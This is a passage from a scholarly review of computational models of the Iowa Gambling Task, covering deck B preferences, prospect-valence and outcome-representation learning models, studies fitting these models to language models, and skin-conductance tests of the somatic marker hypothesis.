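Six of the eight entries simulate the ventromedial patients' damage. The two ACT-R entries both do this by removing the emotional term, which leaves five different accounts of what the patients have lost. The net score alone is not enough to distinguish these accounts. The Iowa patients took only slightly more bad cards than good ones, so a model needs only a mild preference for the decks that pay 100 dollars. That preference can come from forgetting old losses, failing to recall them, never learning their size or not revising its early evaluation of the decks. Reproducing the rise and fall of the score over five blocks is harder, but five averages are still a weak test of a model with two or three adjustable parameters.

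Other data could distinguish between the models, starting with the order of each patient's choices after the first 1,250-dollar loss, including how soon the patient returns to that deck and how long the patient then stays. The few published figures are evidence against the idea that learning stops early.

Shuffling the cards would distinguish the two learning-rate accounts more clearly. Koluman and colleagues found that their simulated patient still took more than half its cards from the good decks when the order was random. A player who remembers little beyond the latest card should do badly in any order, because most cards from deck B pay 100 dollars without a penalty.

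Counting the patients' choices from each deck would test Frank and Claus's division of labour. If the patients have kept their sense of how often a deck pays, they should avoid deck A and divide most of their choices between B and D. If they are chasing the larger win, they should also draw often from A.

In the reversed version of the task, about half the cards in deck G end in a gain, more than in any other deck, and G is one of the good decks. A player guided only by frequency should therefore do well on this version, but the Iowa patients did not. Frank and Claus did not run their network on these decks, and its performance on them may depend on how it registers a card that brings both a gain and a loss.

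To test the memory account, researchers could ask patients during the game which result from each deck comes to mind first, and then which decks are bad. If Fum and Stocco's account is right, patients should mainly recall wins. If a patient readily recalls the 1,250-dollar loss and still takes the next card from deck B, that behavior would need a different explanation, such as a broken connection between knowledge and choice.

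None of these tests would show whether the signal that guides healthy players involves the body. That would require a model that predicts both each choice of card and the skin conductance before it. Modellers could then compare two versions fitted to the same players, one in which the bodily response affects the next choice and one in which it is only a by-product of the deck's value.

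## Healthy players and later choice models, 2007 to 2026

Many healthy people avoid deck A but keep drawing from deck B, which has a rare 1,250-dollar penalty. Most of the modellers who simulated brain damage believed that healthy people preferred the good decks, so they began by adjusting a program until it did too. Wilder and colleagues had noted the preference for deck B in a 1998 study of schizophrenia. In 2007 Ching-Hung Lin, Yao-Chu Chiu and colleagues in Taiwan asked whether deck B was a disadvantageous deck.

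### Deck B

In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted the choices of Maia and McClelland's two groups of undergraduates deck by deck.

| Average cards per game | Open questions | Detailed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Deck A | 14.40 | 14.50 |
| Deck B | 27.00 | 21.95 |
| Deck C | 30.65 | 30.95 |
| Deck D | 27.95 | 32.60 |
| Good decks (C and D) | 58.60 | 63.55 |

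Both groups took significantly more cards from deck B than from deck A. In the group with open questions, deck B was about as popular as the two good decks. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the students were pursuing frequent wins, and that neither hidden emotions nor conscious knowledge guided them towards long-run profit. They call the 2005 exchange between the Iowa group and its critics unwarranted because both sides had assumed that healthy players are foresighted.

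That goes too far. Someone picking at random would take 25 cards from each deck, so 27 is not a strong preference, and 22 is slightly below chance. Decks B and D also win equally often, on nine cards in ten, yet the students with the detailed questionnaire took about ten more cards from D, so they must have paid some attention to the size of the losses. The counts show that healthy players tolerate deck B much better than deck A.

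Chiu and colleagues also suspect that the detailed questionnaire led students to avoid deck B. The evidence is weak, because the two groups did not differ significantly on any deck when compared directly.

Chiu and colleagues examine two students whose choices didn't seem to match what they knew. One drew from deck B eleven times in the first 20 choices, lost money, and still liked the deck because "it seemed like you could win a lot of money". The other took 22, 32, 17 and 29 cards from decks A to D. Maia and McClelland had called this random play, while Chiu and colleagues see a preference for B and D, the two decks that rarely lose. The counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, since a player choosing at random would produce a spread at least that uneven in about one game out of seven.

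The wider literature is stronger evidence of a preference for deck B than these two cases. In 2020 Lee and colleagues found 86 studies that reported choices for each deck, and 58 of them showed this preference. Chiu and colleagues then examined the 41 studies that compared patients with a control group, and in 23 of them the controls averaged more than 25 cards from deck B.

The Soochow gambling task, which Dai and colleagues describe, separates the frequency of winning from long-run profit more cleanly than the Iowa task. Its bad decks win on four cards out of five, and its good decks lose on four out of five. One bad deck pays 1 dollar four times and then loses 5.25 dollars, while its good counterpart loses 1 dollar four times and then pays 5.25 dollars. Healthy people choose the bad decks more often. The frequency of wins clearly matters, but people need not be counting them. A player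 with a short memory would make the same mistake, because the latest card from a bad deck is usually a win.

### Healthy play as a standard for patients

Researchers who compare patients with controls assume that healthy people learn to prefer the good decks, play in much the same way as each other, and try all the decks before settling on the best. In *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2013), Helen Steingroever and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam found little support for any of these assumptions in two literature reviews and eight data sets. Healthy people often preferred the decks with rare losses, varied widely in how they played, and did not switch decks less as the game went on.

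If healthy people also keep switching decks until the end, as in the last result, the ventromedial patients' return to a bad deck like B is not a symptom in itself. Only how early they return and how long they stay can distinguish them from healthy players.

The variation among healthy people is a problem in clinics. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, note that the standard criteria classify many healthy people as impaired. Overman and Pierce (2013), in *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants*, argue that researchers can interpret patients' scores only against a healthy baseline, which should come from conditions that let people play at their best.

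A player who takes 36 of 100 cards from deck B and 8 from deck A has a net score of 12, and so does a player who takes 22 from each. The first prefers deck B, as many healthy people do, but more strongly. The second ignores deck A's frequent penalties, which healthy people seldom do. A researcher who reports only the net score would give both players the same diagnosis.

The comparison with patients still has some value. The net score separated patients from controls in 28 of the 41 clinical studies, including 12 in which the controls also took more than 25 cards from deck B. Across many conditions, patients play worse than healthy people on average. But the data from healthy players weaken the explanation that controls play well because they look ahead and patients play badly because they cannot.

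The finding is also awkward for the somatic marker hypothesis. A loss of 1,250 dollars is the most upsetting event in the game, so it should leave the strongest marker, yet healthy players go back to the deck that caused it. If the nine pleasant cards leave markers as well, as Damasio could answer, then markers do not reliably promote long-term gain, and a modeller has to know how a large loss is weighed against many small wins.

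Frank and Claus's simulated lesion predicts that patients favour decks B and D, but healthy people show part of this pattern too. The pattern can therefore indicate damage only if the player also neglects deck C.

### Curved values and loss aversion

The expectancy-valence model could not produce a preference for deck B, so in 2008 Ahn and colleagues replaced its formula for valuing outcomes with one from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people judge gains and losses. Fridberg and colleagues later combined the new formula with the original prediction-error rule. Modellers call the result PVL-Delta, short for prospect valence learning with the delta rule, where "delta" is another name for the prediction error.

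The model first subtracts the loss on a card from the win and then converts the net result into a felt value:

felt value = (net result)^α, if the net result is zero or more

felt value = −λ × (size of the net loss)^α, if the net result is below zero

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the size of an outcome matters. At 1, a win of 100 dollars feels twice as good as a win of 50, and at 0 all wins feel the same. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. When λ is 2, a loss feels twice as bad as an equal win feels good.

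The prediction-error rule then uses the felt value to update the chosen deck's expectancy. The softmax rule turns the expectancies into choices, using a multiplier θ = 3^c − 1 that stays constant throughout the game.

The table gives the average felt value of a card from each of the original decks, with money counted in hundreds of dollars.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, λ = 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
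| α = 0.5, λ = 1 | −0.09 | +0.56 | +0.35 | +0.49 |
| α = 0.5, λ = 2 | −0.69 | +0.22 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| α = 1, λ = 2 | −1.00 | −1.40 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

In the second row, deck B is the best deck. Its penalty, a net loss of 1,150 dollars, feels only 3.4 times as bad as a 100-dollar win feels good, so nine such wins outweigh it. Deck A loses the same amount in five smaller losses, which together feel worse than one big loss because the scale is curved. The third row gives an order much like that of the healthy students, with C and D on top, then B, then A.

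Subtracting first has a side effect. On half of its cards deck C pays 50 dollars and costs 50 dollars, and PVL-Delta gives these cards a felt value of exactly 0. Dai and colleagues doubted that people feel nothing when this happens, since the pleasure of the win may not cancel the sadness of the loss. In their version the player evaluates the two amounts separately:

felt value = win^α − λ × loss^α

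With α at 0.5 and λ at 2, such a card now has a felt value of −0.71. They combined three ways of valuing outcomes, three learning rules and two choice rules into 18 models, and fitted them all to data from 26 opiate users and 27 controls who had played both the Iowa and the Soochow games. The best model in both games valued wins and losses separately. Its parameters for each person were also the most consistent across the two games, which is some evidence that they reflect the person as well as the cards.

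The winning model also used a decay rule, in which every deck's expectancy fades a little after each card and the chosen deck then gains the full felt value of the new outcome:

new expectancy = A × old expectancy + felt value (chosen deck)

new expectancy = A × old expectancy (other decks)

A is the share of the old expectancy that the rule keeps. The rule lets a deck's expectancy grow larger than any outcome the deck has paid. With A at 0.9, an old expectancy of 10 and a new outcome worth 5, the expectancy rises to 14. Decks that a player draws from often therefore build up high expectancies even when each card is mediocre. The rule can fit choices well for the wrong reason, by treating a habit of staying with a deck as a high expectancy for it.

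### Habit, frequency and exploration

Worthy, Pang and Byrne dealt with this confusion in 2013 by giving habit its own term. Their value-plus-perseveration model keeps a PVL-Delta expectancy for each deck and adds a persistence score, which changes after a win or a loss on that deck and fades with time:

total value = w × expectancy + (1 − w) × persistence

The weight w sets how much the player's choices depend on each deck's value and how much on a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices. The model has eight parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 100 choices.

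In 2018 Haines, Vassileva and Ahn introduced the outcome-representation learning model, usually shortened to ORL. It drops the curved value scale. Instead, the player learns two things about each deck, the average amount it pays and how often it wins. The equations below follow Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*:

new average = old average + rate × (net result − old average)

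new frequency = old frequency + rate × (sign of net result − old frequency)

The sign is 1 for a net win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a net loss. The player has one learning rate for wins and ties and another for losses. After each card, the model also moves the frequency scores of the three other decks a little in the opposite direction:

new frequency of another deck = old frequency + other rate × (−sign ÷ 3 − old frequency)

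A win on deck B makes the other decks look slightly worse, and a loss makes them look slightly better, which helps the player leave a deck that has turned bad. The "other rate" is the loss rate after a win and the win rate after a loss. *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns* (Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues, 2024) gives these two rates the other way round, so anyone copying the equations would need to resolve the difference.

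A persistence score, set to 1 ÷ (1 + K) for the deck just chosen and divided by 1 + K for every other deck, records recent choices whatever their outcome. The deck's total value is then:

total value = average + βF × frequency + βP × persistence

The weight βF measures how much the player cares about winning often, and βP measures how strongly the player sticks with recently chosen decks. A negative βP means the player prefers to switch.

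A player draws nine cards in a row from deck B, with both learning rates at 0.1. As in the earlier examples, the average is in hundreds of dollars. It is +0.57 after eight wins and falls to −0.64 after the big penalty. The frequency score falls only from 0.57 to 0.41, because the penalty counts as one loss however large it is. If βF is 0, the player has good reason to leave deck B. If βF is 2, the average and the weighted frequency score add up to +0.19 for deck B, compared with −0.28 for each of the three untried decks, so the player is still drawn to deck B.

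If the adjustment from other decks is ignored, the long-run frequency scores approach 0 for deck A, 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.8 for D. With βF at 1, the totals are −0.25 for A, +0.55 for B, +0.75 for C and +1.05 for D. The order from best to worst is D, C, B, A, the same as for the students who answered the detailed questionnaire.

Ligneul (2019), in *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*, objects that a player in this model never combines the size and probability of a reward into one expectation. The objection seems mistaken, since the running average of net results already reflects both. It is stranger that the player counts frequency twice, once in that average and again separately.

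No part of the model represents the body, but researchers have used it to study emotion. *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning* (2025) reports that alcohol and a bad mood both changed how people learned from wins but not from losses. However, a mood that someone is already in when they start the task is not a somatic marker.

Ligneul started from a habit that earlier models had missed. He cut the games of 504 healthy players into runs of four choices and found that the player had tried all four decks in 11.1 percent of the runs. Random choice would produce 9.4 percent, and shuffling each player's own choices gave only 6 percent. His model therefore adds an exploration score to the value of each deck. The score drops to 0 when the player draws from the deck and then climbs back towards a personal bonus, φ, for as long as the player leaves the deck alone:

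new exploration score = old score + rate × (φ − old score)

A positive φ makes neglected decks attractive whatever they have paid, and a negative φ makes a player prefer familiar ones. The model scores each outcome as win^θ − loss^θ, without loss aversion, and older values decay. Among 153 players from a study of ageing, the 90 younger adults tried all four decks in four consecutive choices more often than the 63 older ones (16.5 against 10.5 percent of the time) and had a higher φ. The model formalizes Maia and McClelland's suggestion that players sometimes take a bad card to find out more. It also implies that some choices from the bad decks reflect curiosity about what a deck now holds rather than the player's feelings about losses.

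### Three tests of a choice model

PVL-Delta and ORL can both reproduce healthy people's ranking of the decks, PVL-Delta with a curved utility function and ORL by tracking how often each deck wins. Reproducing the ranking is therefore too easy a test, so modellers use three harder ones.

The usual starting point is fit. Multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to a person's actual choices gives the likelihood, L, of the whole game. A model with more parameters can nearly always reach a higher likelihood, so researchers add a penalty, for example in the Bayesian information criterion:

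BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of choices) − 2 × ln(L)

A lower score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is better. A model that gives every deck a 25 percent chance on every choice scores 277 over 100 choices. Each parameter adds a penalty of 4.6 points, so the eight-parameter perseveration model must score about 14 points lower than a five-parameter model before the penalty to tie with it.

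A good fit can mislead, because the model predicts each choice using the person's real earlier choices. A rule that mostly predicts "the same deck again" will fit well for anyone who tends to stay with one deck, even if it doesn't capture why they chose that deck. In the second test, the model plays whole games on its own with the fitted parameters, drawing cards and learning from them, and the researcher checks whether these games resemble real players' games.

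A model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. In *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* (2014), Ahn and colleagues fitted three models to amphetamine users, heroin users and healthy people. The perseveration model predicted the next choice best in every group. PVL-Delta predicted it worst but simulated games well, with the decks in roughly the right order for all three groups.

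Ligneul compared his model with five others on the 504 players, who came from a public collection that Steingroever, Fridberg and colleagues (2015) assembled from ten studies and described in *Data from 617 healthy participants performing the Iowa gambling task*. Given a player's real earlier choices, his model predicted the next deck correctly 59.2 percent of the time and the perseveration model 58.7 percent, which is no real difference. When the models generated all the choices in a game, accuracy fell to 42.5 and 39 percent, with chance at 25 percent. Ligneul built his model to capture players' tendency to try four different decks in a row, but its simulated players did so fewer than half as many times as the real players (1,993 against 5,247).

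The third test measures how well fitting a model recovers known parameter values. For each model, Ligneul simulated games with the parameter values estimated from real players, fitted the model to those games and correlated the new estimates with the original ones. The average correlation was 0.81 for his model, 0.77 for ORL, 0.71 for PVL-Delta and 0.70 for the perseveration model.

Loss aversion had low correlations, 0.55 in PVL-Delta and 0.48 in the perseveration model, and Ligneul concluded that the game is not well suited to measuring it. The equations may explain why. Suppose two players know the average felt value of each deck and choose with θ at 2, but one has an α of 0.5 and a λ of 2, and the other has an α of 0.3 and a λ of 3.

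| Expected cards out of 100 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, λ = 2 | 4 | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| α = 0.3, λ = 3 | 2 | 28 | 37 | 34 |

The second player is 1.5 times as averse to losses as the first, but the two games would be almost impossible to tell apart, because a flatter scale shrinks the large losses and a higher λ enlarges them again. The order of the choices adds some information, but evidently not much.

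Ligneul also checked whether fitting identifies the right model, and found that it often failed. When he simulated players with PVL-Delta or the perseveration model, each of the other models fitted the simulated games better on at least one measure than the model that had generated them. Even if the perseveration model described real people perfectly, researchers using the usual comparison might still choose a different model.

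The Amsterdam group stressed another limit of fit in *Absolute performance of reinforcement-learning models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (2014). A model can fit better than its competitors and still be poor, in which case its parameters are not a reliable guide to psychology. In their 2013 comparison, Steingroever and colleagues had found that all three models seldom produced some patterns common among real players, and they wrote that the search for a suitable model was not over.

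Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues continued that search by asking what share of each model's possible parameter settings leads to each kind of game. They simulated about 778 million settings for each of the two newest models.

| Share of settings that produce the pattern | Expectancy-valence | PVL-Delta | ORL | Ligneul's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good decks over bad | 58.5% | 59.6% | 86.6% | 30.5% |
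| Bad decks over good | 15.3% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Rare losses (B, D) over frequent losses (A, C) | 7.5% | 11.8% | 8.2% | 47.1% |

Ligneul's model has the most even spread and fitted best in a pool of 1,428 games from 45 data sets. These results suggest that the search for a better model may be over. But the pool is less varied than its size implies, since it includes 40 simulated players, half of them generated by Ligneul's model, and several sessions by the same people under different kinds of brain stimulation.

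The shares also depend on the cutoffs chosen for parameters with no natural limits, such as ORL's weight on frequency. A model that can easily produce every pattern is useful for describing a varied group of players, but it makes few predictions that could turn out wrong. Seven months later, Yang, Xie and Wang (2025), in *Forgetting phenomena in the Iowa Gambling Task*, added a changing rate of forgetting and a preference for the first deck, and reported that their model fit the same 504 players better than five established models did.

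### The same player a month later

A test of a person's decision-making should give similar scores a month apart unless the person has changed. Earlier studies of the gambling task found correlations of 0.36 to 0.61 between two sessions on the same day and 0.27 to 0.35 between sessions two or three weeks apart. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues had 50 students play twice, a month apart. The correlation for the share of good cards was 0.37, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.63. With that correlation, someone who scores 20 points above average the first time would be expected to score about 7 points above average the second time.

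Part of the problem is that the second game is not the same test, because healthy people improve when they repeat it, as five did in 1994, and some improve more than others. Chance also plays a large role in 100 choices, and the score does not separate luck from differences between players.

Sullivan-Toole and colleagues therefore fitted ORL to both sessions of all 50 students at once. This joint model uses each student's estimates from one month to steady those from the other, and it pulls extreme values that rest on little evidence toward the group average. The correlations between the two months then ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 across the five parameters. Students who learned faster from losses reported more depression, and those who stuck with their decks reported less anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The good-card score was not related to depression or anhedonia.

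This is progress for research on groups, but the joint model estimates how strongly the underlying traits would correlate if they could be measured without error. A doctor who tests one patient once has only 100 noisy choices, and an estimate from them may be far less stable than that correlation suggests. The links with symptoms also come from an exploratory search in a small convenience sample of undergraduates, so another group would need to replicate them.

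The same caution applies to the earlier map of patients from the expectancy-valence model. If a healthy student's score changes this much in a month, one session is weak evidence of a permanent trait in a patient, and differences between small groups may partly reflect the day they played.

### Language models at the card table

A choice model needs only a list of choices and outcomes, so researchers can fit it to any player, including a language model. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the task to five language models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and compared them with 120 people who received the same instructions. Descriptions of the Iowa decks are widely available online, so the researchers reworded the task and changed the payoffs to make it harder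 for a model to recognise.

All five systems had higher net scores than the human players, and Claude had the highest median. All but GPT-4o came close to two standard programs for this kind of problem. In the last ten rounds, the human players chose decks C and D about equally. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini leaned towards D, which has rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards C.

Li and colleagues then fitted the prospect valence model with the decay rule. All five systems had higher A, α and choice consistency than the people did. All except GPT-4o also had a higher λ, and GPT-4o's λ was no different from the people's. Li and colleagues interpreted these results as a stronger reaction to outcomes, particularly bad ones.

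Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, but in the decay rule it is the share of the old value that is kept from one card to the next. When A is 0.9, an outcome from ten cards ago keeps 35 percent of its weight, compared with 0.1 percent when A is 0.5. A higher A therefore means a longer memory. Li and colleagues say this too, but they also say that people weigh recent and past outcomes more evenly than the systems do, and a lower A implies the opposite.

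A second comparison reached the opposite result. In *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with three language models, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. They ran each model as 48 separate players, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. To keep the models from using descriptions of the task in their training data, they replaced the deck letters with random strings and varied which string went with which deck. Without the reasoning prompt, both GLM models repeated the same choices without adapting, and the researchers excluded those games.

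DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more money than the students as a whole and about as much as the best 48 students. Ligneul's model fitted both people and machines best. The systems again chose more consistently, but this time the people had the higher decay parameter, meaning that past outcomes influenced their choices for longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this human advantage might come from emotional systems such as somatic markers, which language models lack.

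The decay parameter has the same role in both studies, so their results conflict, with one finding longer memory in machines and the other in people. The systems, payoffs, prompts and fitted equations all differed, and any of these could explain the conflict. The appeal to somatic markers is therefore premature. A language model usually has the earlier cards in its input as text, so a low decay value means only that its next choice depended mostly on the latest results, not that it forgot the earlier ones as a person would. If missing markers caused the low values, the five systems in the earlier study should have had low values too.

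The two kinds of model can also work together. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioLLMAgent*, joined ORL to a language model to simulate people with addictions and the effects of therapy. They first prompt the language model to take on a persona, such as someone following a therapist's advice, and have it play a full game. They average its choice probabilities over all the cards and convert them into one fixed score for each deck. This score then enters every choice of the simulated player:

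combined value = (1 − ω) × ORL value + ω × persona score

The weight ω sets how much the persona's score affects the player's valuation of a deck. If ORL assigns deck B a value of +0.19 after the big penalty, the persona scores it at −1 and ω is 0.25, the combined value is −0.11, so the persona's advice changes the player's mild liking for the deck to a mild dislike.

Zuo and colleagues fitted the model to 350 people in six data sets, including Maia and McClelland's 40 students and groups of heroin and amphetamine users. The simulated games resembled the real ones, and the core parameters could be recovered, with correlations above 0.67. Larger language models responded to changes in the prompt as intended, but small ones did so less reliably.

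Zuo and colleagues also simulated a community of connected players and gave it a health score. The score was 0.70 with no help, 0.75 when selected individuals received therapy, and 0.95 when everyone received education. They present these results as a source of hypotheses, which is right because they wrote the prompts that represent therapy and education themselves.

The persona score resembles a somatic marker in that it adds a push for or against a deck to a separately learned value. But a marker develops from the player's own wins and losses, while the persona score is the same on the first card as on the hundredth, which makes it more like a warning from a friend. In BioLLMAgent, any emotion a patient has must already be in the ORL parameters, which describe choices and contain no bodily state.

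### Loss aversion without a body

Four of the five language models in the 2025 study came out as more loss-averse than people. In people, loss aversion suggests dread before a penalty and pain after it. The models have no heart rate or sweat glands, and the study gave them no substitute for these bodily signals.

In the prospect valence model, λ is the factor by which losses must be multiplied to reproduce the choices. A player who keeps a tally and works out that deck B loses 25 dollars a card on average will drop it soon after the first big penalty. The model cannot represent a tally, so it can fit the same choice only through the felt value of the loss, by raising α, λ or both. The systems that scored near the optimum had higher values of both, which could therefore reflect good arithmetic rather than a strong aversion to losses.

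An experiment can at least check whether the parameter changes with the thing it is named after. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* compared games from 20 people who had been told to attend to wins and treat losses as less important with games from 19 who had played normally. The Amsterdam researchers expected loss aversion (λ) to be lower in the first group. The same instruction would be easy to give to a language model. If its λ also fell, that would show that the parameter measures how much weight a player gives to losses, whatever the reason, including an instruction.

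A better test for language models would include a choice outside the card game that requires no learning, such as a 50–50 bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100. The bet has a positive expected value, but a loss-averse model should still decline it, whereas one that had only worked out which decks were better would accept. Researchers have begun to study the separate question of whether anything inside a model resembles an emotion, using emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity associated with emotion concepts.

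Machines can have a high λ without any bodily reaction, so a high λ in a person does not by itself show that the body took part in the choice.

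## Later tests of the bodily signal, 2009 to 2025

If a bodily signal such as sweating steers people towards the good decks, it should distinguish good decks from bad ones before people begin to choose well. It should also predict the next choice better than past wins and losses can on their own. If people sweat because they already know which decks are bad, the difference should appear later. The Iowa recordings of the 1990s and Maia and McClelland's 2004 experiment could not show which explanation was right, because neither combined skin recordings with detailed questions about the decks.

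### Sweat and knowledge in the same players

Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, combined the two. They had 32 students play a computer version of the game for real money. At the same points in the game as in 1997, half the players answered the Iowa group's open questions and half filled in Maia and McClelland's questionnaire. Players had to consider the decks for five seconds before picking a card. A recorded voice shouted "Yippee!" at each win and "Doh!" at each loss, and the researchers used these sounds to match the skin recording to the cards.

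Of the 32 players, 27 showed that they could tell a good deck from a bad one, at around card 40 on average. They took significantly more good cards than bad ones only after that point. The other five stayed close to chance throughout.

The anticipatory responses did not differ between the decks, either before or after the players knew which decks were bad. The players therefore learned to play well without a detectable warning signal in their skin responses. The result is also a problem for the Iowa group's critics. If knowing that a deck is bad makes people sweat before choosing it, the responses should have differed later in the game.

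Differences between the decks appeared only after players turned a card. Wins from the bad decks produced larger responses than wins from the good decks, but only once players knew about the decks. Fernie and Tunney suggest that these players were relieved to have escaped a penalty. The bad decks also pay twice as much, but that alone should have produced a difference from the start. Penalties from the bad decks produced larger responses before players knew about the decks than afterwards, and Fernie and Tunney allow that this early reaction might be the first step in forming a marker.

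As in 1997, the questions came ten cards apart, too far apart to show whether knowledge came just before or just after the better choices. The study was also too small to rule out a slight difference in anticipatory sweating.

In some other experiments, the anticipatory response also appeared late. In a 2006 study by Gutbrod and colleagues, healthy players preferred the good decks well before their anticipatory responses began to differ. Guillaume and colleagues found in 2009 that players who knew more about the decks did better, as did players who sweated more before choosing from the bad decks, but the two measures were unrelated. This could mean that knowledge and the bodily response contribute separately to good play, although the researchers asked players what they knew only at the end of the game.

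Xu and Huang (2020), in *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision*, propose a sequence that would reconcile many of these findings. In roughly the first 30 cards, players learn something about each deck from their bodily reactions to wins and losses, without being aware of it. Anticipatory responses and conscious knowledge then develop together and strengthen each other, and late in the game knowledge is enough to guide choices. Researchers who average sweating over all 100 cards would miss this sequence. But Fernie and Tunney's players reached the last stage without showing the anticipatory responses that the sequence predicts.

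### Twenty studies pooled

Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, searched for every study that recorded healthy people's bodily responses while they played the Iowa task. They found 20 studies with 1,364 participants, and 17 of the studies had usable data for at least one of two analyses. One analysis tested whether people with stronger anticipatory responses played better, and the other tested whether people responded more before bad decks than before good ones.

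| | Response and performance | Bad decks against good decks |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 15 | 8 |
| People | 1,147 | 678 |
| Pooled correlation | .22 | .10 |
| Plausible range | .17 to .27 | .04 to .16 |
| Weight of the largest study | 40% | 68% |
| Unseen null studies needed to cancel the result | 247 | 26 |
| Sign of publication bias | No | Yes |

Both results support the hypothesis, but weakly. A correlation of .22 means that the strength of the anticipatory response accounts for about 5 percent (.22 squared) of the variation in how well people play. Of 100 people with above-average responses, about 57 would play better than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Net scores in Fernie and Tunney's two groups had standard deviations of 22 and 29. On that scale, a player whose anticipatory response is one standard deviation stronger than average would take, on average, about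 three more good cards in a hundred.

The true relation could be stronger, because poor measurement weakens correlations. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues found a correlation of .37 between scores from two games a month apart. If that is a fair estimate of the score's reliability, the response would correlate about .36 with a perfectly measured score and account for only about 13 percent of the differences in scores. Even a strong correlation could arise if sweating followed good learning without causing it.

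In 14 of the 15 studies in the first analysis, the researchers subtracted the response before good decks from the response before bad decks and correlated the difference with performance. Simonovic and colleagues sometimes describe the result as a relation between performance and the overall strength of the response, which the difference does not measure. A person who sweats equally heavily before every card has a strong response but a difference of zero, and the response gives them no guidance in choosing a deck.

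The comparison of decks is the weaker of the two findings. Its largest effects, .73 and .77, come from two studies of 12 people each. Without them, the pooled effect would drop to about .08, using the weights given by Simonovic and colleagues. The results of the small studies were also lopsided in a way that usually means some small studies with null results are missing.

One study by Ottaviani and Vandone, with 445 participants, dominates both analyses. Xu and Huang say that participants with larger anticipatory responses played worse, but Simonovic and colleagues, using figures from Ottaviani and Vandone, report a positive correlation of .21. Xu and Huang probably misread the study, since their table describes a negative relation between early responses and buying insurance. If the study's correlation were negative, the pooled correlation would fall from .22 to about .05.

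Simonovic and colleagues gave the studies quality scores of 10 to 16 out of 18, and the scores did not predict the size of the effect. But no study reported how large an effect its sample could detect, and only four said they had followed a standard procedure for measuring skin conductance. The measurement period ranged from five to ten seconds. Skin conductance recovers slowly, so the reaction to one card can overlap with the anticipation of the next. Only two studies controlled the room temperature, which affects sweating. Simonovic and colleagues think such errors may have hidden part of the effect, and conclude that the response may be "a correlate of good performance rather than a cause of it".

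### Balloons and money machines

Almost all of this evidence comes from one card game. *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) describes three studies in which Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow used a different game. Players pumped up a balloon on a screen and earned points with each pump. They could bank the points at any time, but lost them if the balloon burst first. Players sweated more after a burst, so a bad outcome did produce a bodily response. However, how much they were sweating at a given moment was unrelated to whether they then pumped again or banked.

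Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a game that requires reversal learning. Players chose between two "money machines", each of which either won or lost 10 points. One machine won half the time throughout. The other won 70 percent of the time for the first 40 choices and 30 percent after that. In a second, longer study, it went back to 70 percent after choice 120. After each choice, players also saw what they would have won or lost on the other machine. Each study had 36 players.

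The table shows how well players chose in the last 20 choices of each phase and whether their sweating beforehand predicted their choices. An odds ratio below 1 means a larger sweating response went with a lower chance of picking the better machine, as the somatic marker hypothesis predicts.

| Study and choices | Better machine, last 20 choices | Odds ratio for sweating beforehand |
|---|---|---|
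| First study, 1 to 40 | 13.8 | 0.60 |
| First study, 41 to 100 | 10.4 | 0.93 |
| Second study, 1 to 40 | 14.6 | 1.02 |
| Second study, 41 to 120 | 12.4 | 0.78 |
| Second study, 121 to 200 | 12.5 | 1.10 |

Only the 0.60 was statistically significant, and it disappeared when Wright and Rakow allowed for how far into the game each choice came. Sweating and choices had probably both changed as the players gained experience, with no link between them from one choice to the next. Although the two studies were nearly identical, players sweated more after losses in the first and more after wins in the second.

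Wright and Rakow do not conclude that the hypothesis is false, because a prediction can fail when some other assumption in the experiment is wrong. They name assumptions that might be at fault. Players saw both outcomes, so they could do well by switching whenever the other machine had done better, without forming any opinion of either machine. A marker attached to a machine would then be useless. Skin conductance may also be a poor measure of what Damasio meant. And the studies were small. Wright and Rakow calculate that a researcher needs 783 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .10, and they recommend at least 750 people for each condition of future experiments. In the meta-analysis, only Ottaviani and Vandone's study came close to that size, and no other had more than 135 people.

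The argument about switching does not fit the players' choices well. Someone who followed the switching rule would settle into picking the better machine 14 times in 20, which is close to what players did before the first change. After the change, they would recover within a few choices and pick the better machine about 13 times in the next 20, but the players in the first study did so only 8 times. Those players were evidently still relying on their old evaluation of the machines, and a marker could attach to a learned evaluation of this kind.

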